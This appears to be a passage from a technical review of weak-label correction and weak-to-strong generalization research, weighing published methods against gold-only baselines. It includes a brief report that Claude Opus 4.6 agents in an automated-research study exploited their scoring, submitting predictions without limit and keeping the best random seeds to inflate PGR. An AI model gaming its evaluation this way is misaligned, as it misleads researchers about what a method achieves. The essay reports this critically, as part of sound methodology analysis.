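If the model starts at 70%, the ceiling is 90% and the method reaches 88%, recovery is 90% regardless of how well the model would do with gold labels alone. If 100 gold labels alone take the model to 89%, the company doesn't need the method. If they take it only to 75%, the method adds 13 points.

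Gold-only baselines come closest to the full-data score on easy tasks. On film-review sentences, Gao and colleagues got within about two points of that score with a few dozen gold labels. A correction method that nearly matches the full-data score on such a task may therefore do no better than a gold-only baseline.

### A filter for what the strong model already knows

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a strong model on a weak teacher's labels, except on questions the strong model can probably already answer correctly. They first test the strong model, Qwen-14B, on science questions from ARC and grade its answers against the gold labels. They then train a classifier to estimate, from a question, the probability that the model will answer it correctly. They call this probability P(IK), short for "I know".

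On a new task, a question with a P(IK) above 0.8 gets the strong model's own answer as its training label. For other questions, the training label is 0.9 times the weak label plus 0.1 times a weighted average of the labels of similar questions. If the weak teacher gives a 90% probability that an answer is correct, and the average for similar questions is 20%, the training label is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

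The pipeline uses gold labels in two places. The weak teacher trains on correct labels for half of each task's examples, which can mean up to 10,000 gold labels out of 20,000 examples. The classifier also needs the correct answers to the ARC questions.

The next table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen-14B on yes-or-no versions of three question-answering tasks, with the smaller Qwen-1.8B as the weak teacher.

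| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels as they stand | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Smoothed weak labels, no ARC labels | 89.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| Weak labels, with the classifier trained but not used | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Classifier used to select labels, no smoothing | 90.2 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| Full method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Gold ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The classifier shares its weights with the strong model, so training it on the ARC answers changes the strong model even if its predictions go unused. The third row shows that this training alone gave 1.9, 1.7 and 0.9 points of the full method's gain of about 2.5 points on each task. Using the classifier to select labels then added less than a point. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the ARC labels as extra training data, although smoothing without any ARC labels also helped on two of the three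 tasks.

Lang and colleagues don't report a gold-only baseline, such as Qwen-14B fine-tuned on the ARC answers and tested on the three tasks. An appendix charts Qwen-14B's accuracy when prompted with a few examples, but they use it to show which tasks are hard rather than as a baseline.

The gold ceiling beats the full method by 2.8 to 6.5 points. If it used about as many labels as the teacher's 10,000, it also serves as a gold-only arm for the teacher's labels, but the paper doesn't give the ceiling's label count. In the method's defence, the small teacher is meant to stand in for a human supervisor, whose training would not be part of the company's labelling budget. The same defence applied to the weak teacher in Mallen and Belrose's experiments.

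With the much weaker GPT-2 as the teacher, the method reached 68.6% on BoolQ, compared with 65.9% for the uncorrected weak labels and a ceiling of 89.9%. A gold-only baseline could score below the method or anywhere in the 21-point gap between the method and the ceiling, so the ceiling helps little in deciding whether to use the method.

### A filter for the weak teacher's answers

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judge the weak teacher's answers instead. They train a small neural network to predict whether an answer is correct, using the teacher's internal activations at the answer's last token. The training questions have known answers and come from MMLU for multiple-choice tasks and from MATH for mathematics. They then apply the network to other datasets without using new gold labels, and train a stronger student model on the answers with the highest trust scores.

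About 98% of the answers that the filter kept were correct, even though the Qwen3-0.6B teacher averaged 52.6% on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of four of the eight students. The OLMo2 students learned from OLMo2-1B and the Qwen3 students from Qwen3-0.6B.

| Student | No training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Most confident answers, five-example prompt | Trust filter | Same number of gold labels |
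|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Training on the filtered labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on gold labels for five of the eight students, better for one and worse for two. This gold baseline is easier to match than a ceiling set by training on far more data, because the gold-trained student gets only as many examples as the filter selected.

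The gold-trained student isn't a gold-only baseline either, because it uses labels from the target benchmarks, while the filter uses labels from MMLU. No baseline is a student trained directly on the filter's MMLU labels and then tested on the same five benchmarks. Such a student might do well, because MMLU has the same multiple-choice format and an untrained model may partly lack practice with that format. Qwen3-14B's 6.6-point gain from randomly chosen labels also suggests this, since the teacher that produced them was right only about half the time.

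The fourth column gives results for a few-shot baseline, in which Uzunoğlu and colleagues put five worked examples in the teacher's prompt and kept the answers the teacher was most confident in. For Qwen3 students, the results were within 0.6 points of those from the trust filter, which was trained on MMLU labels, and were slightly better for the smallest student. The filter had a clearer advantage with the larger OLMo2 students, up to 3.0 points.

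The filter added less in mathematics. Qwen3-8B scored 18.9% on the test problems before reinforcement learning. Training raised this to 26.0% with randomly chosen answers from Qwen3-1.7B, 26.6% with trust-filtered answers and 27.4% with gold labels. The randomly chosen answers therefore gave 84% of the gain from gold labels, and the filter raised that share to 91%.

Recovery figures from the two papers aren't comparable, because Lang and colleagues measure recovery from the weak teacher's accuracy and Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure it from the untrained student's. If Uzunoğlu and colleagues had measured it from the teacher's 52.6%, Qwen3-14B would have a recovery of 78% before any training.

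### A separate error rate for every example

In CleanRM, Pan and colleagues correct the labels used to train reward models, which score a language model's answers so the language model can learn to give better ones. People tend to agree that an answer is bad if it books a meeting for the wrong time, but they may disagree about whether practical advice is better than sympathy. A single error rate for the whole dataset can't represent both cases.

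CleanRM therefore estimates two rates for each answer x. One, μ(x), is the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and the other, ν(x), is the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. If the observed label r is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the estimate of the true label is

(r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, an observed 1 becomes 1.17 and an observed 0 becomes −0.5. Neither is a possible label, but for a good answer they average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, which is the correct label.

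The method learns the rates from a small clean set by adjusting them until the noisy examples, with their estimated true labels, resemble the clean examples as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by optimal transport, the smallest total distance needed to move one set of points onto another. Two examples are farther apart if their texts or labels differ. The reward model then trains on the noisy labels with the noise-corrected loss described earlier, using each answer's own rates.

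The clean set is 5% of the training data. HelpSteer, one of the three datasets, has about 37,000 examples, so its clean set has roughly 1,800 gold labels. Pan and colleagues corrupted the validation labels in the same way as the training labels, so model selection used no additional gold labels.

The table compares methods by R², the share of variation in the correct labels that the model's scores explain. Always predicting the average label would give an R² of 0. The two middle rows are simple averages of the published scores.

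| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels as they stand | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| 12 correction methods without gold labels | 0.168 | 0.429 | 0.728 |
| 8 correction methods with gold labels | 0.163 | 0.442 | 0.735 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the highest R² on every dataset. The eight other methods that used gold labels did barely better than the twelve that didn't, so either these gold labels contain little extra information or those methods use them badly. A reward model trained on the gold labels alone would help show which, but the main results don't include one. The underlying model had already been trained to score answers, so 1,800 gold labels might be enough to adapt it.

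Pan and colleagues also varied the number of gold labels. With a fifth of the clean set, CleanRM's R² stayed above 0.47 on UltraFeedback and above 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF, even at the highest error rate they tested. This is encouraging for CleanRM, because a gold-only model's performance would probably drop more if it lost four-fifths of its training labels. But the chart has no gold-only curve, so it doesn't show whether a gold-only model's results ever cross CleanRM's.

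### Learning which annotators to trust

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, need no gold labels to train their model. They need only to know which annotator supplied each label. If the model gives class y a probability P(y), the method assumes that annotator i will choose y with probability

βᵢP(y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

where K is the number of classes and βᵢ is the annotator's expertise, between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives a review a 90% chance of being positive. An annotator with β = 0.8 should label it positive with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. For an annotator with β = 0, the probability is 0.5 whatever the model predicts, so that annotator's labels have no effect on the model.

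Training adjusts the model and the β values together. An annotator whose labels fit the patterns in everyone's labels gets a higher β and more influence. The company could treat its five keyword rules as five annotators, although a rule's mistakes are not the random guesses that the formula assumes.

The tests on real annotations used four datasets and two sizes of the language model Flan-T5. On the three datasets whose annotators varied widely in quality, REALM did best in all 12 comparisons, beating the strongest alternative by 2.9 points on average. When classifying Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not, with one label per comment, the smaller model scored 92.4% with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary training on the same labels. The gold-label ceiling was 96.3%. On the fourth dataset, which trained raters had labelled with fairly uniform quality, REALM made almost no difference.

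The mixed quality was partly a result of how the annotators were selected. Ghiasvand and colleagues ranked them by how often they agreed with the gold labels, then kept only those at the top and bottom. For the personal-attack dataset, they chose the top 150 and bottom 150 of 4,048 workers. An ordinary crowd would have more people in the middle, so distinguishing good annotators from bad ones would help less. Anyone who had the gold labels for such a ranking could also drop the bad annotators and train on the rest.

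REALM's learning rate for the β values is also hard to choose without gold labels. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, Flan-T5-base scored 41.9% at one candidate rate, 0.1, and 65.7% at another, 0.5. Ghiasvand and colleagues chose a rate using one run and kept it for the others. If they used gold labels to choose it, those labels should be counted in the total.

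Some of the largest gains come from tests with simulated annotators who would be easy to detect. In one test, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. Flan-T5-large scored 26.3% on PIQA after ordinary training on these labels and 76.5% with REALM. But PIQA questions have two possible answers, and most of the labels were wrong, so ordinary training had taught the model to pick the wrong answer. Reversing its predictions would have given 73.7%. A few dozen gold labels would have been enough to spot the problem.

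One of the real datasets consists of sentences from film reviews, which makes it similar to the company's task. REALM's best score there was 91.7%, with Flan-T5-large and all the crowd labels. Gao and colleagues got 92.7% on another set of film-review sentences, with RoBERTa-large and 32 gold training labels. The models and test sentences differ, so this doesn't show which approach is better, but it is a good reason to run both on the same data.

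### The gold labels in each pipeline

The next table summarises the main results of the four papers.

| Paper | Gold labels and their use | Gold-trained model for comparison | Gold-only arm with the method's own labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Up to 10,000 per task to train the weak teacher; ARC answers to train the filter (number not stated) | Ceiling; number of labels not stated | Not reported | About 2.5 points above uncorrected weak labels on three tasks, with the stronger teacher |
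| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | MMLU or MATH answers to train the filter | Same number of examples as the filter selected | Not reported | From 0.6 points below to 0.9 points above the gold-trained student on multiple-choice tasks |
| Pan and colleagues | 5% of the training labels, roughly 1,800 on HelpSteer, to estimate error rates | Not reported | Not reported | R² higher than the best of 20 other correction methods by 0.01 to 0.05 |
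| Ghiasvand and colleagues | None in training; gold labels to choose the annotators | Ceiling; gold labels for all the training examples | Not reported | 2.9 points above the best alternative on average, with annotators of mixed quality |

The ideal comparison for REALM is less obvious, because a user could train it without any gold labels. A gold-only curve would still be useful, since it would show how many gold labels the crowd labels can replace.

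### Converting a score into a number of gold labels

Khan and Misri's study of message routing includes the learning curve that the four papers lack, though it doesn't test a correction method. They compared their pretrained model with a simple classifier that counts words and short strings of characters, training both on the same examples. Before any training on these examples, the pretrained model scored 69.4%.

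| Clean training examples | 143 | 564 | 987 | 1,413 | 2,108 | 2,818 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, % | 74.3 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 84.8 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Counting classifier, % | 52.6 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 85.9 |

This curve shows how many clean examples it would take to match any correction method tested on the same task. When 20% of the labels contained the consistent mistakes described earlier, the model scored 79.4%. Perfect correction would bring it back to 86.9%, the score it reaches with about 2,100 clean examples. A method that reached 82% would match training on about 860 clean examples. If it needed 900 gold labels to do so, it would have gained nothing over the gold-only baseline.

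The choice of baseline also affects that conversion. The counting classifier needed about 1,450 examples to reach 82%, so using it as the gold-only baseline would overstate the correction's value by almost 70%. The pretrained model may be undertrained at the small sizes, because it got only 12 updates with 143 examples. Training it for 54 passes instead of 4 raised its accuracy to 76.2%, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

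Correcting weak labels can't always raise accuracy much. With 10% of the labels wrong at random, accuracy was 86.7%, so Khan and Misri couldn't detect any harm, though they couldn't rule out a loss of up to 1.7 points. Random errors in 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 3.4 points with the full training set and by 5.6 points with half of it. Correction can therefore help more when weak labels are scarce, at least on this task.

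A language model wrote both the training and test messages. Real messages are probably more varied, so the company might need more examples to reach the same accuracy.

### What correction can do that a few gold labels can't

A good filter may be useful on many tasks. Suppose training one takes 1,000 gold labels, and the gold-only baseline needs 200 labels per task to match the filtered results. The filter then saves gold labels overall from the sixth task onwards, provided that weak labels are cheap and the filter keeps working on new tasks.

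The experiments give some support to that proviso. The MMLU filter worked on five other multiple-choice benchmarks, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that filters got worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Lang and colleagues measured how often their classifier assigns a higher P(IK) to a question the model can answer than to one it can't, where chance is 50%.

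| Task | Classifier trained on the same task | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science | 92.1 | 89.3 |
| CosmosQA, common sense | 88.0 | 79.9 |
| BoolQ, reading | 85.1 | 79.0 |
| Winogrande, common sense | 73.4 | 63.6 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 69.3 | 47.7 |

The ARC classifier worked nearly as well as a specialised one on other science questions, but was no better than chance on mathematics. The company would therefore need some gold labels from each new task to check the filter, which reduces the saving. The gold-only baseline may also be reusable, since a model fine-tuned on MMLU or ARC answers may improve on several related tasks. The argument for a reusable filter therefore depends on the same missing comparison with that baseline.

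Correction can also account for which examples are likely to be wrong. When Pan and colleagues gave CleanRM one error rate for the whole dataset, its R² fell from 0.343 to 0.100 on HelpSteer, and by 0.06 and 0.11 on the other two datasets. They had simulated errors whose rate varied between examples, so this shows that the method can exploit such variation when it exists.

There is some evidence that labels are least reliable on the cases that are already hard. Khan and Misri had a second language model label their test messages. It disagreed with the original labels on 37 of 1,065, and their fine-tuned model was wrong on 40% of those 37 but only 12% of the rest. In about half of the disagreements on multiple-choice questions, the second model picked the wrong answer that was easiest to confuse with the original one. Simulated labelling errors may not capture this pattern well. Khan and Misri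 cite NoiseBench, a 2024 benchmark on which real labelling errors were considerably harder to handle than simulated ones.

### What four papers can show about the field

The four papers are not a random sample of research on weak labels, so they can't show how often such papers leave out the gold-only arm. Even a random sample of four would be weak evidence. If half of all papers included that arm, all four would lack it about one time in 16. Other recent researchers do include it. Lam and colleagues, for example, compared EXPONA with a network trained on the same gold labels, although the network was weak.

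The papers provide even less evidence of how often correction fails. Estimating that would require running the missing comparisons and counting how many correction loses. This would usually take little extra work, because the researchers already have the gold labels, the pretrained model and the test set. For CleanRM, it would mean adding one model to a comparison that already has 22.

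## When gold labels cannot be had for the cases that matter

All four of those papers had gold labels, but in some important cases nobody has any. Suppose an AI system writes a million lines of complicated code for a company, and the company wants to know whether the code is safe to run. If no expert can tell, nobody can produce gold labels for such code, so the gold-only baseline is impossible. The company would have to rely on weak labels alone.

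### Small models in place of human supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues designed an experiment around this premise in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They expected future AI systems to surpass people, who could then supervise them only weakly. To study this problem with the models available at the time, they had a small language model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system.

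They fine-tuned the small model (the teacher) on gold labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned the large model (the student) on these weak labels. For a ceiling, they fine-tuned the large model on gold labels instead. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the earlier recovery formula with the teacher's score as the start:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

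If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches the ceiling. PGR does not account for how well the student could do before training on the weak labels. If the student already scored 75% with a prompt and no labels, PGR would still be 0.5, although the weak labels had added nothing.

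The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The table shows the main results, which are now mostly of historical interest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers; often above 0.5 for the largest students | The confidence loss, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and largest student |
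| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Training models of intermediate size in turn, each on the labels of the one before |
| Predicting which chat answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to write the answers, ignoring the preferences, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small, which may be why Mallen and Belrose saw no benefit from it with Llama-3 8B.

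Gold labels would have helped even in this experiment. On the language tasks, using gold labels rather than weak labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 0.1. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because their setup assumes gold labels are unavailable. They also put five gold-labelled examples in the prompt on seven of the tasks. For the largest models, this was competitive with fine-tuning on gold labels on many of those tasks. In those cases, weak labels were of little use unless even five gold labels were unavailable.

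They also give two reasons why the experiment's results may be too optimistic for superhuman systems. A model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, so it may learn to copy its supervisors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model. GPT-4 had also probably read human answers to similar questions in pretraining, whereas what a superhuman system knows may not appear in any text.

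### Weak-to-strong results since 2023

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. The main task was again to predict which chat answer people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

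This doesn't show that weak labels can replace gold ones. The agents couldn't see the gold labels, but they guided their search with PGR scores, which can't be computed without gold labels. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they also exploited the scores, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the best.

The agents' methods also didn't always transfer. The best one worked for checking mathematics and code as well, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. A method that estimates the teacher's error rates separately for each example had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to elicit Sonnet 4's own judgement of the answers.

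Results on multi-step tasks are mixed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trains Llama3-8B on a weaker model's attempts at interactive tasks and reports recovering up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance. Somerstep and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' solutions to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Training on refined versions of those solutions still gave worse results than training on a more capable model's solutions, which stood in for gold labels.

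### Expensive labels and impossible ones

Mallen and Belrose assume that gold labels are expensive but not impossible to get, which is probably true of many difficult cases. A team of security specialists might need a week to decide whether one program is safe. At $10,000 per program, 50 gold labels would cost $500,000, which is absurd for film reviews but may be reasonable for a system that writes code for banks. A company can afford to pay more for each label if a strong model needs only a few.

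Weak labels can still help when a few gold labels are available. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on gold labels for some of their language tasks, and it averaged 72% accuracy. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%. Fine-tuning the model on gold labels alone reached 82%, so the weak labels improved the probe but didn't beat the best gold-only method.

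If gold labels really are impossible to get for the hard cases, correction methods must do without them too. Researchers then have only weak labels for choosing settings, estimating error rates and deciding when to stop on those cases, and they can't measure whether the correction worked. The lack of gold labels therefore rules out the baseline, but it isn't evidence that correction would succeed.

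### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

People may still be able to label easier cases correctly, and a model trained on those may also improve on the hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on questions with known answers. They sorted the questions by several measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. They then gave Llama 2 70B either easy or hard examples and tested it only on hard questions. They used 8 or 10 examples for in-context learning, and 160 for linear probes and a memory-saving form of LoRA.

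They measured the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, hard examples or no examples. Unlike PGR, this measure uses the strong model's accuracy without labels as its baseline, so it doesn't count knowledge that a plain prompt would have brought out. The table shows results for in-context examples, with 95% confidence intervals.

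| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | Combine 1 or 2 facts | Combine 4 or 5 facts | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

The estimates are high, but only the ARC figure is precise. The StrategyQA interval includes zero, so that result doesn't show that easy examples helped. SGR is hard to measure when the gap is small. For instance, on MMLU questions of both levels, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%.

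Very easy examples helped less. When Hase and colleagues tested the model on college questions, SGR was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third grade. Easy examples can still be the better purchase if hard labels are more expensive. When hard labels cost twice as much, linear probes trained on easy questions did better on hard ones more often than not, because the same money bought twice as many labels.

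All of the test questions have answers that people know, and some may have been in Llama 2's pretraining data. The results may not carry over to questions that nobody can answer, such as unsolved scientific problems.

### Where easy labels stopped helping

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a much less favourable conclusion. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of thousands of language models. Their formula gives a model of ability θ the following chance of answering a question of difficulty β correctly:

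1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 12% chance when the question is two units harder. The researchers split each of six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty and fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on one group at a time. They tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine groups and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning.

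Fine-tuning helped most on questions about as difficult as the training questions. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly towards the harder half. Training on the hardest questions could also reduce accuracy on easy ones. On GSM8K, fine-tuning transferred moderately well across difficulty levels for the Qwen models, but mostly didn't for the Llama models.

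Kordi and colleagues suggest that Hase and colleagues overestimated how well training on easy examples works, partly because two or three broad levels of difficulty overlap too much. But Hase and colleagues also compared easy labels with hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared them with no labels and left out the results of training and testing on the same group. A small gain in the later comparison could therefore mean that easy labels transfer badly, or that labels of any difficulty would have helped little. On ARC, training on one group gave almost no gain on any other, which could fit either explanation. Kordi and colleagues' models had also already learned to follow instructions, so they had less to gain from seeing the format than the untuned Llama 2 used by Hase and colleagues.

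The two studies also disagree about which questions are hard. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty mostly had little relation to their own measure, which is based on difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Difficulty for people determines which cases they can label, while difficulty for models determines whether the model is likely to have the right answer. Labels on easy cases should therefore help most with cases that are too hard for people to label but not too hard for the model to answer.

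Similar evidence comes from another kind of training, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that students trained only on very easy or only on very hard mathematics generally did worse than students trained on a mixture. A company that can't label its hardest cases should probably still label some as hard as its experts can manage.

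### Why a few labels can elicit knowledge but not teach much

Hase and colleagues think their examples elicited knowledge the model already had rather than teaching it new skills. Burns and colleagues hoped weak labels would do the same. A simple calculation shows why elicitation takes few labels.

Suppose pretraining has left a model with 1,000 plausible ways to sort the company's reviews, such as by sentiment, genre or length. One of them is right, and each of the others gives the wrong label to at least 10% of reviews. The chance that a particular wrong one agrees with all 100 gold labels is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The chance that any of the 999 does is at most 2.7%, so 100 labels are very likely enough to identify the right one.

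Now suppose a model must answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about unrelated facts that were not in its pretraining data. A hundred labels supply 100 of the answers, and the model has to guess the other 900. Its expected accuracy is (100 + 450)/1,000, or 55%. No training method can do better, because the facts are unrelated.

Most tasks lie between these extremes. A few examples can teach a model the company's rule that a lukewarm review counts as negative, because the rule is short, even though it is new to the model. A few examples can't teach it organic chemistry. If a model fails to improve, that does not prove it lacks the knowledge, since elicitation can also fail. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments on exam questions, for example, even 1,024 labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew.

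Training on a weak teacher's labels may also teach the student things it didn't know. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy, and examines complementary knowledge as a possible explanation. If the two made independent mistakes, the teacher would be right and the student wrong on 28% of questions (0.7 × 0.4). The student could learn from those, provided it didn't also pick up the teacher's mistakes.

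### How an experiment could tell the two apart

If accuracy rises after training, the labels may only have shown the model how to format its answers. Hase and colleagues checked for this by prompting the model with trivially simple questions in the same format as the test. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format alone didn't explain the gains.

To separate elicitation from teaching, researchers could pretrain two copies of a model, leaving one subject, such as organic chemistry, out of the second copy's data. They would then give both copies the same 50 organic chemistry labels and test them on other organic chemistry questions. The first copy should improve much more than the second if the labels mainly elicit knowledge, and by a similar amount if they mainly teach. Zhu and colleagues did a rough version of this when they compared RoBERTa models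 with different amounts of pretraining, but they varied the whole pretraining set rather than one subject.

An easier experiment would use invented facts, such as the side effects of drugs that don't exist. Researchers would train a model on some of these facts and test it on unrelated ones. The model can't have learned the test answers, so its accuracy should stay at chance unless the questions contain clues. If the same number of labels about real drugs raises accuracy on other real drugs, and those answers can't be worked out from the training examples, the gain is good evidence that training elicited what the model had already learned. In both cases, the untrained model needs a well-formatted prompt, or a gain from learning the format could be mistaken for elicitation.

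The learning curve gives weaker evidence. Accuracy should rise quickly and then level off if training elicits what the model already knows, and rise slowly and steadily if training teaches it unrelated facts. But accuracy also rises quickly when the model learns a short new rule, so the curve alone can't distinguish elicitation from teaching.

### Gold labels from the wrong cases

A gold set of easy questions doesn't represent the target cases, and other gold sets can have the same problem. For example, the company might have 100 expert labels for reviews of last year's comedies but want to sort reviews of every kind of film. More comedy labels would reduce the random error but might never teach the model how people praise a horror film.

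In the simple model of the crossover, the gold-only baseline then has an error of e₀ + d + c/n, where d is the extra error that comes from the mismatch. The crossover point becomes

n* = c/(b − d)

With c = 5 and b = 0.05, the baseline needs 100 gold labels to catch up when there is no mismatch and 250 when d = 0.03. If d is 0.05 or more, it never catches up. This is probably the best case for weak labels, because the rules can label every kind of review, including those the expert never saw.

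The same mismatch affects correction methods that use those 100 labels. Suppose the expert labels only clear reviews, and the rules are right on 90% of clear reviews but only 50% of ambiguous ones. If a fifth of all reviews are ambiguous, the rules' real accuracy is 82%, but a method that estimates it from the expert's labels will get about 90%. A mismatch can also make filters less effective, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues found when they changed the task format.

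The company can avoid most of this by giving its expert a random sample of the reviews it wants to sort. If it sends only the hardest ones, the model may do worse on ordinary reviews, as some of Kordi and colleagues' models did after training on hard questions. The sample also stops being random if the expert skips every review that is too difficult to judge.

### Mistakes in the gold labels

Even a careful expert gets some labels wrong. At a 5% error rate, a set of 50 labels contains 2.5 mistakes on average. The company has about a 48% chance of getting two or three wrong labels, an 8% chance of none and a 10% chance of five or more.

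If the mistakes are random, they do limited damage. By the earlier approximation for two classes, each label is worth (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 0.81, of a correct one, so the 50 labels are worth about 40 correct ones. Having a second expert check them all would cost about as much as buying 50 more, but checking would raise their worth to at most 50 correct labels, whereas buying more would raise the total to about 81. On this estimate, checking is better only when the error rate is above about 15%.

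If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will score about 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), and a perfect model will score 95%. Random mistakes shrink the difference between two models by a tenth but don't favour either. Consistent mistakes can favour one model over the other. If the same expert labelled the training and test reviews and always misreads sarcasm, the gold-only baseline may learn the same mistake and score higher for it, while a corrected model that gets sarcastic reviews right would lose points.

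Mistakes are also more common on hard questions. Hase and colleagues cite an estimated expert accuracy of 89.8% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To test how this could affect training, they added wrong labels to MMLU questions, at twice the rate for college questions as for high-school ones. Once the error rates reached 20% for college questions and 10% for high-school ones, a linear probe trained on the high-school questions did better on the college test than one trained on the college questions.

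Real experts' mistakes may do more harm than these artificial ones if the experts share a misconception, since consistent mistakes reduced accuracy more than random ones did in Khan and Misri's message-routing experiment. A second expert with the same misconception wouldn't find these mistakes, so the checker should have different training or use a different method, such as running the code instead of reading it.
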